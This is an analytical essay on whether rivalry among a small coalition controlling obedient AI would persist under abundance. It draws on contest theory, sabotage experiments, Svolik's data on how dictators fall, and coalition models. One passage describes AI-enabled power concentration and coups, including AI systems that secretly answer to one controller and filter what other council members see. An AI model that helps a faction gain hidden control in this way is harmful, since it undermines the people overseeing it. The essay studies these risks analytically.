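# Rivalry inside a ruling coalition as a source of conflict when material goods are abundant

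## The question and the ideas it needs

Rivalry inside a ruling coalition is the struggle for position among the people who together keep a government in power. Historians know it from court factions, palace coups and wars of succession, and political scientists study it as the problem of sharing power in a dictatorship. Wealth, whether land, paying offices or the revenue of a province, has always been a large part of what the rivals fight over. The question is how much of the rivalry would remain if nobody at the top could run short of anything. Artificial intelligence has made this question less hypothetical, because some researchers think that a handful of people who control very capable AI might one day have everything money can buy and need hardly anyone's help to keep it.

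Five such people might be a president, a general, an intelligence chief and two company executives. Together they control the AI systems that run their country's economy and armed forces, and an order takes effect when three of them approve it. They and their grandchildren can have any house, aircraft or medical treatment they ask for.

They can still fight over rank, command, security and succession. Only one of them can rank first. Command matters when they disagree about what the systems should do. If the president wants to impose the old religion by law and one of the executives wants to abolish it, no amount of steel or computing power will satisfy both. Security is scarce because any three members can vote to expel the other two, and a larger house does not protect a member from expulsion. Succession reopens their disputes whenever a member dies or falls ill, because the replacement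 may turn a minority into a majority.

The list is old. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes named three principal causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, diffidence (he meant distrust) and glory. They lead people to fight for gain, safety and reputation, respectively. Abundance would remove most of the reason to fight for gain but leave the other two motives about as strong as before. Some fighting for gain would remain, because Hobbes also held that two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both enjoy it, and only one person can have sole control of an army.

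Some of the four prizes are harder to share than others. All five people could be safe at once if each trusted the other four. They could split command by territory or subject, or take turns at it, but they could not share first place in any of these ways.

### The terms

A *ruling coalition* is the group of people whose joint support keeps a regime in power and who could remove its leader. In a law firm, for example, the partners choose the managing partner and can vote her out. *Outsiders* are the people the coalition governs who do not belong to it, like the firm's clerks and secretaries. Even a rich or famous person is an outsider if the regime does not need their support and they cannot help remove its leader.

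In his 2012 book on authoritarian rule, the political scientist Milan Svolik separated two conflicts that every dictator faces, one with the masses he rules and one with the elites he rules alongside. Rivalry inside the ruling coalition is the conflict among elites, and the question here is how it affects the masses.

*Abundance* means a state in which every member of the ruling coalition can have any ordinary material good at negligible cost, as people in a rich city can already have tap water. The definition covers only the coalition. Outsiders might be comfortable or destitute, and this could depend on what the coalition allows.

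The word "ordinary" also matters, because some goods stay scarce even when production improves. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), divided the economy into a material part, where output can keep rising as production improves, and a positional part, where physical or social limits restrict supply. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, lists Hirsch's examples, including paintings by Old Masters, land along the shore, status symbols and leadership jobs. Land on a particular bay, for instance, would stay limited even if a machine could build any house.

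A *positional good* is a good whose value to its holder depends on having more of it, or a higher place, than others. The usual illustration is a crowd watching a parade. If one person stands on tiptoe, they see better, but if everyone does, they all get sore feet and no one's view improves. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), an essay on Hirsch's book, takes its title from this illustration.

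Scholars define positional goods differently, and one of the differences matters for the five. According to Tyssedal, Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so. The economist Robert Frank means goods whose value depends heavily on comparison with others of their kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean goods whose value to a holder depends on that holder's place in the distribution, which is close to the definition above. The highest place in a ranking is positional on all three accounts, because there can be only one. But Tyssedal also draws from Hirsch the point that people who care nothing for status will still compete for something they want for its own sake if there is too little of it. So modesty among the five would not be enough to prevent rivalry, since someone with no vanity would still have good reason to want sole command to advance a cause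 she believes in. Hirsch also thought leading alone more enjoyable than sharing leadership, which is a small further reason to want sole command.

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one side could profit by breaking it later. Suppose two sisters inherit a house. One offers to sell it in the spring and split the money if the other signs over her half today. Both would be better off with this deal than with a long quarrel, but once the second sister signs, the first could keep the house, so the second refuses.

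The idea is widely used in the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because fighting is costly, two rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. He gave two main explanations for why they sometimes fail: they cannot trust each other's promises, and each side hides its strength and resolve. He gave less weight to indivisible prizes, such as the throne of Spain, because claimants can in principle alternate, draw lots or compensate each other with something else. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. For example, two of the five could agree to hold the top seat in alternate years, but at the end of the first year the one who has to step down is also the one giving the orders, and so could refuse to leave.

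A contract and a court would solve the sisters' problem, but rulers have no court above them. Boix and Svolik (2009) make this central to their account of dictatorship in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. They argue that no independent authority can guarantee that a dictator and his allies will divide the spoils as agreed, because an authority strong enough to do that would also check the powers they want to keep.

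*Obedient AI* is AI that reliably does what its controllers intend, whatever that is, just as a car goes to the hospital or into a crowd depending on how the driver steers. Assuming obedience sets aside two large worries, that AI might pursue its own aims and that it might refuse a criminal order, to focus on what people would do with such a tool. The definition is clear enough when there is one controller, but incomplete when there are several and they become rivals. If five controllers fall out, someone must have decided beforehand whose intentions count, and the system might secretly have answered to one of them all along.

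### Three ways for outsiders to come to harm

A child in a bad divorce can be a pawn, a resource and collateral damage. He is a pawn when his father coaches him to speak against his mother in court, a resource when both parents fight over who gets to keep him, and collateral damage when he lies awake listening to shouting that isn't aimed at him.

*Pawns* are outsiders whom a rival uses as instruments. For example, the general might arm the miners of the north to frighten the president, or the president might fill the capital's squares with demonstrators to frighten the general. Using pawns makes sense only while outsiders can affect which rival wins.

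*Resources* are outsiders whom the rivals fight over as prizes. Rulers once fought over peasants because peasants grew food and paid tax. Obedient AI would remove that reason, but perhaps not every reason. A following can be a positional good, because whichever of the five has the most subjects or admirers has something the others lack.

*Collateral damage* can harm people who are of no use or value to either rival. If one executive shuts off electricity to the other's data centres, hospitals on the same grid also lose power, and patients are harmed even though neither executive had any interest in them.

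The three can affect the same people at the same time, but they depend on different conditions. None of them includes the harm that a fully united coalition might choose to inflict. That would be oppression without rivalry, and it is the baseline for any claim that rivalry makes things worse or better.

### How a small group could come to control AI

The five are invented, but two recent works explain why people take such hypothetical cases seriously. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is a report from the research group Forethought. Both arguments have the same two steps.

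The first step in the argument is that even dictators rely on other people, as Davidson and colleagues point out. They need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern, and workers to produce goods and services, and any of these people can refuse, stall or leak. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Someone has to persuade all of them that the undertaking is at least tolerable. If AI could do their work, and that of soldiers, no one would need to persuade them.

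Replacing staff with AI would not by itself favour a small group, since everyone might have the same AI, so the second step is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow both between AI projects and within them. Rising costs reduce the number of competing projects (they cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027), a project that automates its own research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the rest into a single national effort. Within a project, managers have good safety reasons to keep dangerous capabilities from most employees, and once AI does the research, few human researchers may be left who need access. These restrictions may not bind the chief executive, or a head of state who invokes national security.

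80,000 Hours illustrates the process with a fictional future. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The American government, alarmed by China, puts all AI development under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and the contract to provide its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second firm have systems that draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. They could seize the council outright but do not need to. The profile presents this as a story about how society loses control, but it also shows some members of a ruling coalition quietly gaining power over the rest without violence.

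A story of this sort can show that an outcome is coherent but not that it is likely, and neither source claims otherwise. 80,000 Hours calls extreme concentration far from guaranteed, and allows that AI may turn out less powerful than expected or that regulators may spread the gains. The profile cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but even odds of it automating all occupations only by 2116. A gap of nearly seventy years between answers to such similar questions is a reason to doubt both dates. Davidson and colleagues record evidence against their own forecast of a shrinking field. In a dataset of the most expensive models, they found four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since. Their view that the forces towards concentration are stronger on balance is reasonable, but it is a judgement.

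The Forethought report notes that a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace all of them with loyal AI, including his closest allies. This possibility matters more here than in the report because the five are one another's closest allies. They remain five only as long as none of them can run the systems without the others.

### Four answers and where they part

There are four plausible views of how rivalry within a very rich ruling coalition would play out. The bleakest is that its members would keep struggling over rank and command however rich they were, and that outsiders would suffer for it. The second is that divided rulers check each other and compete for popular support, so outsiders do better under rivals than under a united group. The third is that very rich rivals would settle, because they have an enormous amount to lose and plenty to trade. The fourth is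 that the cure for rivalry is a single ruler too secure to be challenged, who would have no one to fight and little reason to repress.

Much of the disagreement is about whether rivals can trust a deal, and the expectation of a settlement depends on that trust. Wealth makes the bargain more attractive, but the sisters' bargain was attractive too. Those who favour a single secure ruler tend to doubt that near-equals will keep their promises to each other, and propose to remove the need for such promises.

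The positions also differ on whether the rivals' contests affect people outside the coalition. In economics, a *contest* is a competition in which each rival spends resources to raise the chance of winning and does not get them back, as in an election campaign. Five rivals could compete for decades through committee votes, slander and ever larger monuments, and the population might barely be affected. They could also use the armed forces against each other. A person can therefore believe that rivalry is permanent and still think it fairly harmless, provided the rivals do not use weapons.

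The effect of rivalry on outsiders also depends on whether the rivals need them. The view that rivalry protects the population is most vulnerable here, because rivals have no reason to court people whose support is worth nothing to them. If AI did all the work and all the fighting, outsiders would lose their value as allies. They would also lose most of their value as pawns, which would reduce one danger to them. But they would still depend on the same electricity grid as the rivals, so a conflict that damaged it could still harm them.

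## The case that plenty does not end contests over rank

The bleakest of the five views starts from the premise that the supply of high rank is fixed. If one member of a ruling coalition moves up a rank, another moves down, however rich they both are.

Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* that economic growth worsens the scarcity of things nobody can make more of, such as land along the shore. When people have more money left after paying for food and clothes, they bid more for that land, and its price rises. Nobody auctions leadership jobs, so candidates compete for them by spending longer in education and collecting more credentials than their parents needed for the same post, although there are no more posts than before.

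Robert Frank compared spending to keep up with others to an arms race. When neighbouring families all buy larger houses for this reason, they spend more and their ranking stays the same, but any family that stopped alone would fall behind.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that in an economy where AI does most of the work, the relative price of status, human company and artificially scarce goods will rise as the cost of carrying out tasks falls towards zero. Once a machine can make any chair, a chair becomes a luxury simply because a person made it by hand. People already pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods, which gives the prediction some support. If it is right, people will respond to abundance partly by inventing new ways to outrank each other.

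The prospect of abundance gives rivals little reason to cooperate when they are competing over rank. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid progress in AI might bring, argues that a small share of enormous wealth can be worth more than a competitor could expect to gain by fighting for a larger share. That should persuade anyone who wants wealth for its own sake, but not someone who wants the largest share, or sole command for the sake of a cause, because only one competitor can have either, however much wealth there is.

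### What a contest costs

Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that much of economics deals with people who have clear property rights and trade voluntarily. Five rulers with no court above them are not in that position. Economists have a separate theory for contests. Its standard model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, works like a raffle in which your chance of winning equals your share of the tickets.

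Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V to each. If one rival spends x and all of them spend T in total, she wins with probability x/T. An extra pound raises that probability by (T − x)/T². She keeps spending until the next pound adds exactly a pound to her expected winnings, which happens when V(T − x)/T² = 1. Since the rivals are alike, T = nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and the group spends V(n − 1)/n.

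With five rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 16, or 80 in total, for a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth 20. If they had drawn lots, each would have had the same chance and kept the 16. But if four of them spent nothing as agreed, the fifth could win for certain by spending a penny, so an agreement to draw lots needs someone to enforce it.

The waste grows with the number of rivals, from 50 with two to 90 with ten. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* attributes to Posner the stronger claim that rivals spend the full value of the prize. In the raffle, they come close to this only when there are many of them. When the biggest spender always wins instead, each rival does best by keeping her bid unpredictable. Total spending can exceed the prize in a particular contest of this kind, though not on average.

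People often spend more in contests than the theory predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* refers to a long series of laboratory experiments in which contestants did so, often by enough that together they spent more than the prize was worth. Some may have made mistakes, but others may have enjoyed winning or cared more about beating their rivals than about the money, and those motives would not disappear if everyone were rich.

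### The same contest among the very rich

Schroyen and Treich (2016) point out in *The Power of Money* that wealth plays no part in Tullock's model. The model treats a pound as worth the same to everyone, so a billionaire and a clerk who valued the prize equally would spend the same amount competing for it. To study the effect of abundance, we have to assume that money matters less to people who have more of it.

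Each rival has wealth R, spends x on the contest and consumes the rest. Her satisfaction from consumption is the natural logarithm ln(R − x), so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Winning first place adds s, and her chance of winning is x/T, so she maximises ln(R − x) + s(x/T). If s is 1, moving from certain defeat to certain victory is worth as much to her as multiplying her consumption by about 2.7.

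Spending another pound on the contest now lowers her satisfaction by 1/(R − x) and raises it by s(T − x)/T² through a better chance of winning. When equal rivals each spend until the loss equals the gain, x/(R − x) = s(n − 1)/n². With n = 5 and s = 1, the right-hand side is 0.16, so each rival spends 0.16/1.16 of her wealth on the contest, or about 14%.

On this account, abundance makes the contest bigger in absolute terms but does not change its share of the economy. If a rival becomes a thousand times richer, each unit of wealth she burns in the contest matters a thousandth as much to her, so she burns a thousand times as many.

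This depends heavily on the logarithm. The table shows the share of wealth that each of five rivals burns under three assumptions about consumption. In all three, s is 1 and an extra unit is worth the same to someone consuming exactly one unit.

| How satisfaction grows with consumption | Wealth of 1 | Wealth of 10 | Wealth of 100 | Wealth of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (linear) | 16% | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
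| By the same amount with each doubling (logarithm) | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Towards a ceiling (−1 divided by consumption) | 12% | 46% | 78% | 92% |

If satisfaction grows in proportion to consumption, each rival uses up 0.16 units competing whether she is poor or rich, so the share of her wealth used this way tends to zero as she gets richer. If satisfaction levels off faster than the logarithm, the share tends towards one, because more consumption would add very little to a very rich rival's satisfaction.

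The bottom row probably comes closest to abundance as defined here. A person who can already have any house she asks for gains almost nothing from another, which is the main reason to think plenty might make rivalry worse. But some people want resources for projects with no natural end, such as settling other planets, and they may value the thousandth unit nearly as much as the first. They belong in the top row and would use very few resources to compete for rank for its own sake. So a ruler with boundless plans might be easier to share power with than one who has everything she wants, unless her plans require sole command.

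Schroyen and Treich reach a related result for two rivals without assuming a particular utility curve. In what they call a privilege contest, people spend money to win prestige that brings no money back. They prove that when both rivals grow richer together, total spending on the contest rises, provided that each extra pound means less to them than the last. They also find that both spend more when the poorer rival starts to catch up, whereas further gains by the richer rival discourage the poorer one. On this theory, five near-equals would probably spend heavily competing with one another.

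Wealth has the opposite effect in what Schroyen and Treich call an ability contest, where people compete for money through their own effort. Rich people have less use for the prize, so they try less hard. Schroyen and Treich therefore reject any general claim that wealth or poverty leads to conflict. The kind of contest the five are in depends on what they fight with. Robots and computing power have other uses, so rivals who use them to fight over rank are in a privilege contest. If the five fight mainly with their own time and nerve, greater wealth should make little difference to how hard they fight.

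This is a simple illustration in which the rivals are equals who choose once, at the same moment, and cannot make a deal. Nobody has measured s for a ruler, and the logarithmic result depends a good deal on it. Each rival uses up under 2% of her wealth if s is 0.1 and about 44% if it is 5. The calculation also keeps s constant as wealth grows, whereas the view that satisfied people stop gambling for power implies that s will fall.

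The calculation also assumes that the contest works like a raffle, in which spending twice as much as a rival makes a person twice as likely to win as that rival. Schroyen and Treich cite estimates from battle data that imply the side spending twice as much was about 1.6 times as likely to win in seventeenth-century Europe and about 11 times as likely in the Second World War. With the seventeenth-century figure, the five rivals would spend 10% of their wealth on the contest rather than 14%. With the Second World War figure, the calculation no longer works, because each rival would do better to drop out than to match the others' spending. Nobody knows how much doubling spending would improve the odds in a contest between rival AI systems.

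### Paying to pull others down

The models assume that people will make sacrifices for rank even when it brings them nothing else. Economists have tested a similar assumption in the laboratory.

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports an experiment with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Each group began by gambling with money from the experimenters. Two of the four received more than the others in every round, and then a further gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could see this on the screen. By the end, the favoured pair had about £11 each and the other two about £6.

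All four subjects could then pay to destroy one another's money, at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound, depending on the session. They could not keep any of the money they destroyed, screens hid them from each other, and they left one at a time. Someone who cared only about her own money would have destroyed nothing, but 62.5% of the subjects paid to destroy some, and the average subject lost 48.7% of her earnings.

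Confusion does not seem to explain this. When the experimenters dropped the people who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions, the proportion who burned money hardly changed. People were about as likely to burn money when the price of doing so was high as when it was low, although they destroyed less at the highest price. Richer subjects burned about as much as poorer ones, which slightly supports the view that wealth does not stop this behavior, but the gap between £6 and £11 is too small to test that view well.

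The motive is harder to identify. Subjects generally burned the most money from the richest person in the group, as people who cared about rank would. But the two who received no gifts mainly targeted the others' unearned money, which looks more like a complaint about fairness. The favoured pair may have burned the others' money partly because they expected the others to burn theirs.

Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, describes a variant that partly addresses this problem. Everyone made a decision, but the experimenters carried out only one person's, chosen at random afterwards. Retaliating in advance made no sense under this rule, because a subject whose decision was carried out could not be harmed by anyone else's. Almost half of the subjects still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the results suggest that expected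 retaliation accounts for some, but not all, of the burning.

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid everyone the same flat wage, so rank was the only thing left to win, much as it would be in a very rich coalition. The 585 participants were students in Rennes and Lyon. They worked in groups of three that changed every round, turning numbers into letters for up to two minutes at a time, and could read magazines in their cubicles instead.

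Rank alone made people work harder. Participants who saw how they compared with their group solved 28.8 items a round, compared with 23.2 for those who did not. In another version, participants could pay from their wages to lower someone else's score after the work was done, and the victim never learned who had done it. Only about 7% paid in any given round, but 35% did so at least once in ten rounds, and on average a saboteur gave up a fifth of her wage for that round. When the screen showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst, the share who paid at least once rose to 51%. Saboteurs usually targeted the person ranked one place above them.

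When people could sabotage each other, final scores averaged 25.1, about 13% lower than when they could see their rank but could not sabotage. Direct destruction accounted for less than half a point of this drop. The rest came from people doing less work, which Charness and colleagues attribute largely to the hostile atmosphere. This part of the loss may not carry over to an economy that runs on AI, since robots do not get discouraged.

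Both experiments show that some people will pay to lower others even when they gain no money by it. They give little evidence of how much a ruler would give up to do the same. The students in France took home less than €15 on average, and a person may do things with a euro at stake that she would never do if they put her position at risk. Charness and colleagues think higher stakes would bring more sabotage, which may be true, but higher stakes also give people more to lose by getting caught.

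The five could not count on the anonymity the students had. Charness and colleagues review evidence that people destroy less when their victims can find out who did it and hit back, but that when people do destroy something, the chance of revenge can start a vendetta.

A further limit, more important for outsiders, is that neither experiment included bystanders. The money people burned and the scores they cut all belonged to other contestants, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether someone who will pay to hurt a rival will also accept harm to people who are not competing.

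### When competition consumes the surplus

One argument in the debate about who should control powerful AI is harsher because it applies even if nobody enjoys being first. Suppose each of the five controls factories that can build weapons or more factories. If the general sets aside part of his output for comfort or for the public, he has less for defence, and a rival who sets aside nothing may eventually overrun him. How much defence is enough depends on what the others have, so competition can absorb any amount of wealth. On this view, rulers who help ordinary people use up resources they could have put into the struggle, so the winners will tend to be those who care least about ordinary people.

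The part about fear fits the contest model easily. If losing means death, s might be 100 instead of 1, and each of five rivals would then spend 94% of her wealth. Schroyen and Treich describe an earlier model, by Skaperdas and Gan, in which the loser dies. In that model, greater wealth increases spending because a rich rival can afford more and has a better life to protect.

Some theory also supports the claim that callous rulers win. Leininger explains in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that in an ordinary equilibrium with a limited number of rivals and predictable spending, the rivals' total spending is always less than the prize is worth. Their spending can equal the full value of the prize if successful behaviour spreads and unsuccessful behaviour dies out, because this kind of selection favours people who do better than their rivals, even if they make themselves worse off. In the raffle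 for 100, five rivals who care only about their lead over the others spend 20 each instead of 16, for a total of 100. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) find in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Tullock Contests* that rivals may spend even more than the prize is worth.

But this kind of selection needs time and turnover, and five people who hold power for life provide little of either. Giving to the public may also be only a slight handicap. If one ruler gives away 1% of her war chest and the other four give nothing, her chance of winning the raffle falls from 20% to 19.8%. A difference that small would decide who rules only if it built up over many contests, or if the biggest spender always won.

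People who are less worried reply that 1% of output would be enough for everyone outside the coalition. If the economy grew a thousandfold, that 1% would be ten times what the world produces now, so outsiders could be rich by present standards even if the rivals wasted the rest. The online post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* offers a similar reason for thinking that most people might be all right even under an extreme dictatorship. Some who make this reply also expect intense competition to be short-lived, since rivals cannot keep building weapons forever without either using them or settling into a balance. Some would prefer one secure ruler and no competition at all.

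The bottom row of the table gives this reply some support. As each rival's wealth grows from 1 to 1,000, the share she burns competing for rank rises from 12% to 92%, but the amount she has left also rises, from about 0.9 to 76.

But the rivals own what is left, and one of them would have to decide to give part of it away. The record on this is mixed. Many people still die of causes that the world could cheaply prevent, but some groups that get help today would have starved a century ago. A taste for rank could also make the rivals less willing to give. If the five enjoy being far above everyone else, they would lose some of that enjoyment by making outsiders rich, even if they gave up no steel or electricity.

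The argument has a gap, because waste at the top does not necessarily hurt anyone below. It harms outsiders if they would otherwise have lived on the wasted wealth, or if they are in the way of what the rivals spend it on. If the five spend 14% of their wealth on competing statues on the Moon, and would never have given that 14% to anyone, outsiders are no worse off. Nor do squabbles over precedence, like those among the courtiers at Versailles, hurt outsiders who don't have to pay for them. But if the general wants a new missile range and the best site is the valley where the miners live, they would lose their homes even though the range might cost him a negligible share of his wealth.

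## Why people who share power come to fear one another

Fear can start a rivalry even among people who have no desire for higher rank. If each of the five would happily keep her present place for life, she still has to guess whether the others will let her. In a simple example, a member who strikes first survives with probability 0.8. One who waits survives with probability 0.2 if she becomes a target, and is sure to survive if she doesn't. If she thinks there is a chance x that someone will move against her, waiting gives her a survival chance of 1 − 0.8x, so striking first is safer once x is more than a quarter. Her colleagues can make the same calculation, and if they think she is close to that threshold, they become more suspicious too.

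Wealth does not affect this calculation, because it makes survival more valuable equally whether she strikes or waits. Hobbes made a similar argument about distrust. He argued that because some people pursue conquest further than their safety requires, people who would be content with little must also increase their power, or they will not last long.

### A deal without an enforcer

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how a leader and the allies who share power with him come to fear one another. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) explains the argument in words and adds the history.

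Most dictators need allies, and promise them a share of power in return. Bashar al-Asad, who had trained as an eye doctor, had little power of his own when he became president of Syria in 2000. His father had spent his last years assembling old comrades, businessmen and party officials who would back his son.

The leader's position gives him chances to take more than his share of power. He might put a loyal officer in charge of the palace guard, or move a budget from one ministry to another. His allies may not notice, or may not know what the change means. Even a leader who isn't greedy has a reason to do this, because his allies could replace him and he is safer if they have less power. But as he gains power, his allies become less safe.

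No court can order a ruler to give back power he has taken from his allies. The allies can only threaten to overthrow him, and a coup is a poor way to police small breaches of their deal, since it may fail and the plotters may die. If they are unsure whether he has broken the deal, or whether they would win, they have good reason not to act, but each power grab they tolerate makes a later coup harder.

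Svolik concludes that a leader can rise from first among equals to unchallengeable ruler through a series of power grabs, but that few will manage it. For example, if a hypothetical leader needs five successful grabs, and each carries a one-in-three risk that his allies overthrow him, he has about a 13% chance of completing all five.

The model has two lasting outcomes. In a *contested autocracy*, the allies can still threaten to remove the leader, which restrains him imperfectly. In an *established autocracy*, he has so much power that this threat is no longer believable. Svolik classifies Stalin's rule as contested before the purges of the 1930s and established after them. Established autocracy is a form of *personalist rule*, in which no other member of the regime can restrain the leader.

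Established autocrats seldom lose power to their colleagues. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Asad, whose fate was still unknown when Svolik wrote, fled a rebel offensive in December 2024.

### How dictators fell

Svolik found 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by non-constitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

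| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed 68% of these leaders, more than three times as many as uprisings and public pressure did together. This figure overstates a dictator's chance of being removed by insiders, because the count leaves out leaders who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships in the period broke official rules or established conventions. If those are roughly the same departures, insiders forced out a little under half of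 all the leaders who left.

The categories also overlap in some cases. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania counts as the victim of an uprising, but he fell because the army stopped shooting at the crowds. In other countries, generals may have removed a leader because of the crowds outside, and Svolik would attribute those removals to the generals.

Most of these changes were less bloody than the word "coup" suggests. Svolik uses the term for any forced removal by insiders, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after which Khrushchev lived on as a pensioner. According to Gehlbach and colleagues, about a third of leadership changes involved overt violence. Force may still have mattered in the other two-thirds, because a leader who can see that he would lose a fight may go quietly.

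### When a rebellion is worth joining

The threat of a coup restrains a ruler only if his allies would carry it out. In Boix and Svolik's model of that decision, a challenger asks the allies to desert the ruler. An ally who stays loyal gets her usual reward, b, if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who deserts gets what the challenger offered, but suffers a punishment, r, if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds only if more than a share q of the allies desert.

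Nobody wants to rebel alone. If the allies knew exactly what the challenger was offering, a wide range of offers could lead them either all to desert or all to stay, depending on what they expected of each other. Boix and Svolik assume instead that each ally has a slightly different impression of the offer, which is realistic when plotters have to talk in secret.

An ally who is undecided between loyalty and desertion can't tell whether her colleagues are more or less eager to rebel than she is. Every turnout from nobody to everybody therefore looks equally likely to her, and she thinks the rebellion will fail with probability q. If it fails, she receives b for having stayed loyal or loses r for having deserted. Loyalty is therefore worth qb to her, and desertion is worth the offer minus qr, so she deserts if the offer is greater than q(b + r).

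If b is 1, r is 4 and q is a half, a challenger must offer more than 2.5 to bring down a ruler who pays what he promised, but only more than 2 to bring down one who keeps everything for himself (b = 0). An offer of 2.2 would therefore succeed only if the ruler cheats, which gives him a reason to keep his word. If the ruler becomes strong enough to survive until nine-tenths of his allies desert (q = 0.9), the two thresholds rise to 4.5 and 3.6. The same offer would then fail even if he cheats, so this challenger no longer gives him a reason to keep his word.

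Abundance would probably make this fear worse. The ruler's rewards and a challenger's offers would both lose much of their value, but prison or death would be as bad as before. Allies would therefore be slower to rebel, and with less threat of rebellion, the ruler would have less reason to keep promises to them.

### Why the strongest member can be the least safe

Allies who plot together also have to consider what they might do to each other afterwards. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a group has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more power than everyone else combined can remove the others, and the survivors divide the benefits of rule in proportion to their power. Promises are not binding, so the survivors may then turn on each other.

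Gehlbach and colleagues explain this fear with small numbers, which we can apply to three of the five. If one executive has power 3, the intelligence chief 4 and the general 5, any two of them together are stronger than the third and could remove that person.

| Who joins forces | Whom they remove | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Executive (3) and intelligence chief (4) | General (5) | The intelligence chief removes the executive |
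| Executive (3) and general (5) | Intelligence chief (4) | The general removes the executive |
| Intelligence chief (4) and general (5) | Executive (3) | The general removes the intelligence chief |

The executive has a quarter of the total power. She might be tempted to join the intelligence chief in removing the general, because her share would rise to three-sevenths if neither of them then turned on the other. But the weaker partner in any pair can see that she would be removed next, so she refuses to join. All three are therefore safe, even though none of them trusts the others.

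Now add the president, with power 10. He is twice as strong as the general, but the other three have 12 between them, and they remove him. None of them will side with him, because he is stronger than any two of them together and could remove his helpers afterwards. The three can safely act together because they know they will leave one another alone once he is gone.

Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that this resembles the fall of Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues arrested him a few months after Stalin died in 1953. Adding a fifth member with power 20 to represent Stalin makes the whole group stable. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could remove him, but only with the help of Beria, who would refuse for fear of being removed next. While Stalin lived, Beria's colleagues could not remove Beria without Stalin's help either. The numbers are chosen to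 fit the story, so the case illustrates the model but does not test it.

The original three are safe only while their relative strength stays about the same. If the general grows from 5 to 6, nothing happens, because the other two still have 7 between them. If he grows to 8, he outweighs them both and removes them. The other two may be unable to stop this even if they see it coming. When the general reaches 6, the intelligence chief would like to remove him, but he needs the executive's help, and she would be removed either way, by the intelligence chief if she helps or by the general if she doesn't.

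If three members of a coalition with power of 3, 4 and 5 all double their power, to 6, 8 and 10, they are as safe as they were. A fast rise by one member is more dangerous than a slow one because a slow rise gives the others time to catch up. Powell's explanation of war as a commitment problem also depends on rapid shifts in power, since a side that expects to be much stronger soon cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength.

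By the same reasoning, a group of five near-equals is unstable. If their powers are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, any three can remove the other two, and those three would then be safe from each other, since none is stronger than the other two together. The three weakest have the most to gain by acting together, because each gets a larger share with weak partners than with strong ones, so they would remove the two strongest. A group of seven near-equals, however, would be safe. Any majority would have four, five or six members and would itself break up, so at least one of its members would refuse to join in removing the others.

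The model leaves out much that might hold the five together. It assumes that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting, that everyone knows everyone else's strength, and that everyone reasons through to the final outcome. It also assumes that members want a larger share. Members who wanted only safety would gain nothing by purging a harmless colleague, but to spare her they would have to be confident that she was harmless.

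### What has held such deals together

Even so, many ruling groups have lasted for decades. Boix and Svolik attribute much of this to regular meetings. A politburo or ruling council that meets on fixed dates, with rules about who attends and who decides what, gives the leader's allies information they would otherwise lack about whether he is keeping to the deal. This makes them less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. If he cancels the meetings or ignores the rules, they can all see that too.

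A council can expose a power grab, but someone still has to punish it. In China, the main party and state bodies began to meet regularly after Deng Xiaoping's reforms in the 1980s, and the presidency had a limit of two five-year terms. Svolik argues that these rules restrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because each led one of two evenly balanced coalitions, whereas Mao and Deng had followings too large for any rule to restrain them. China abolished the term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023.

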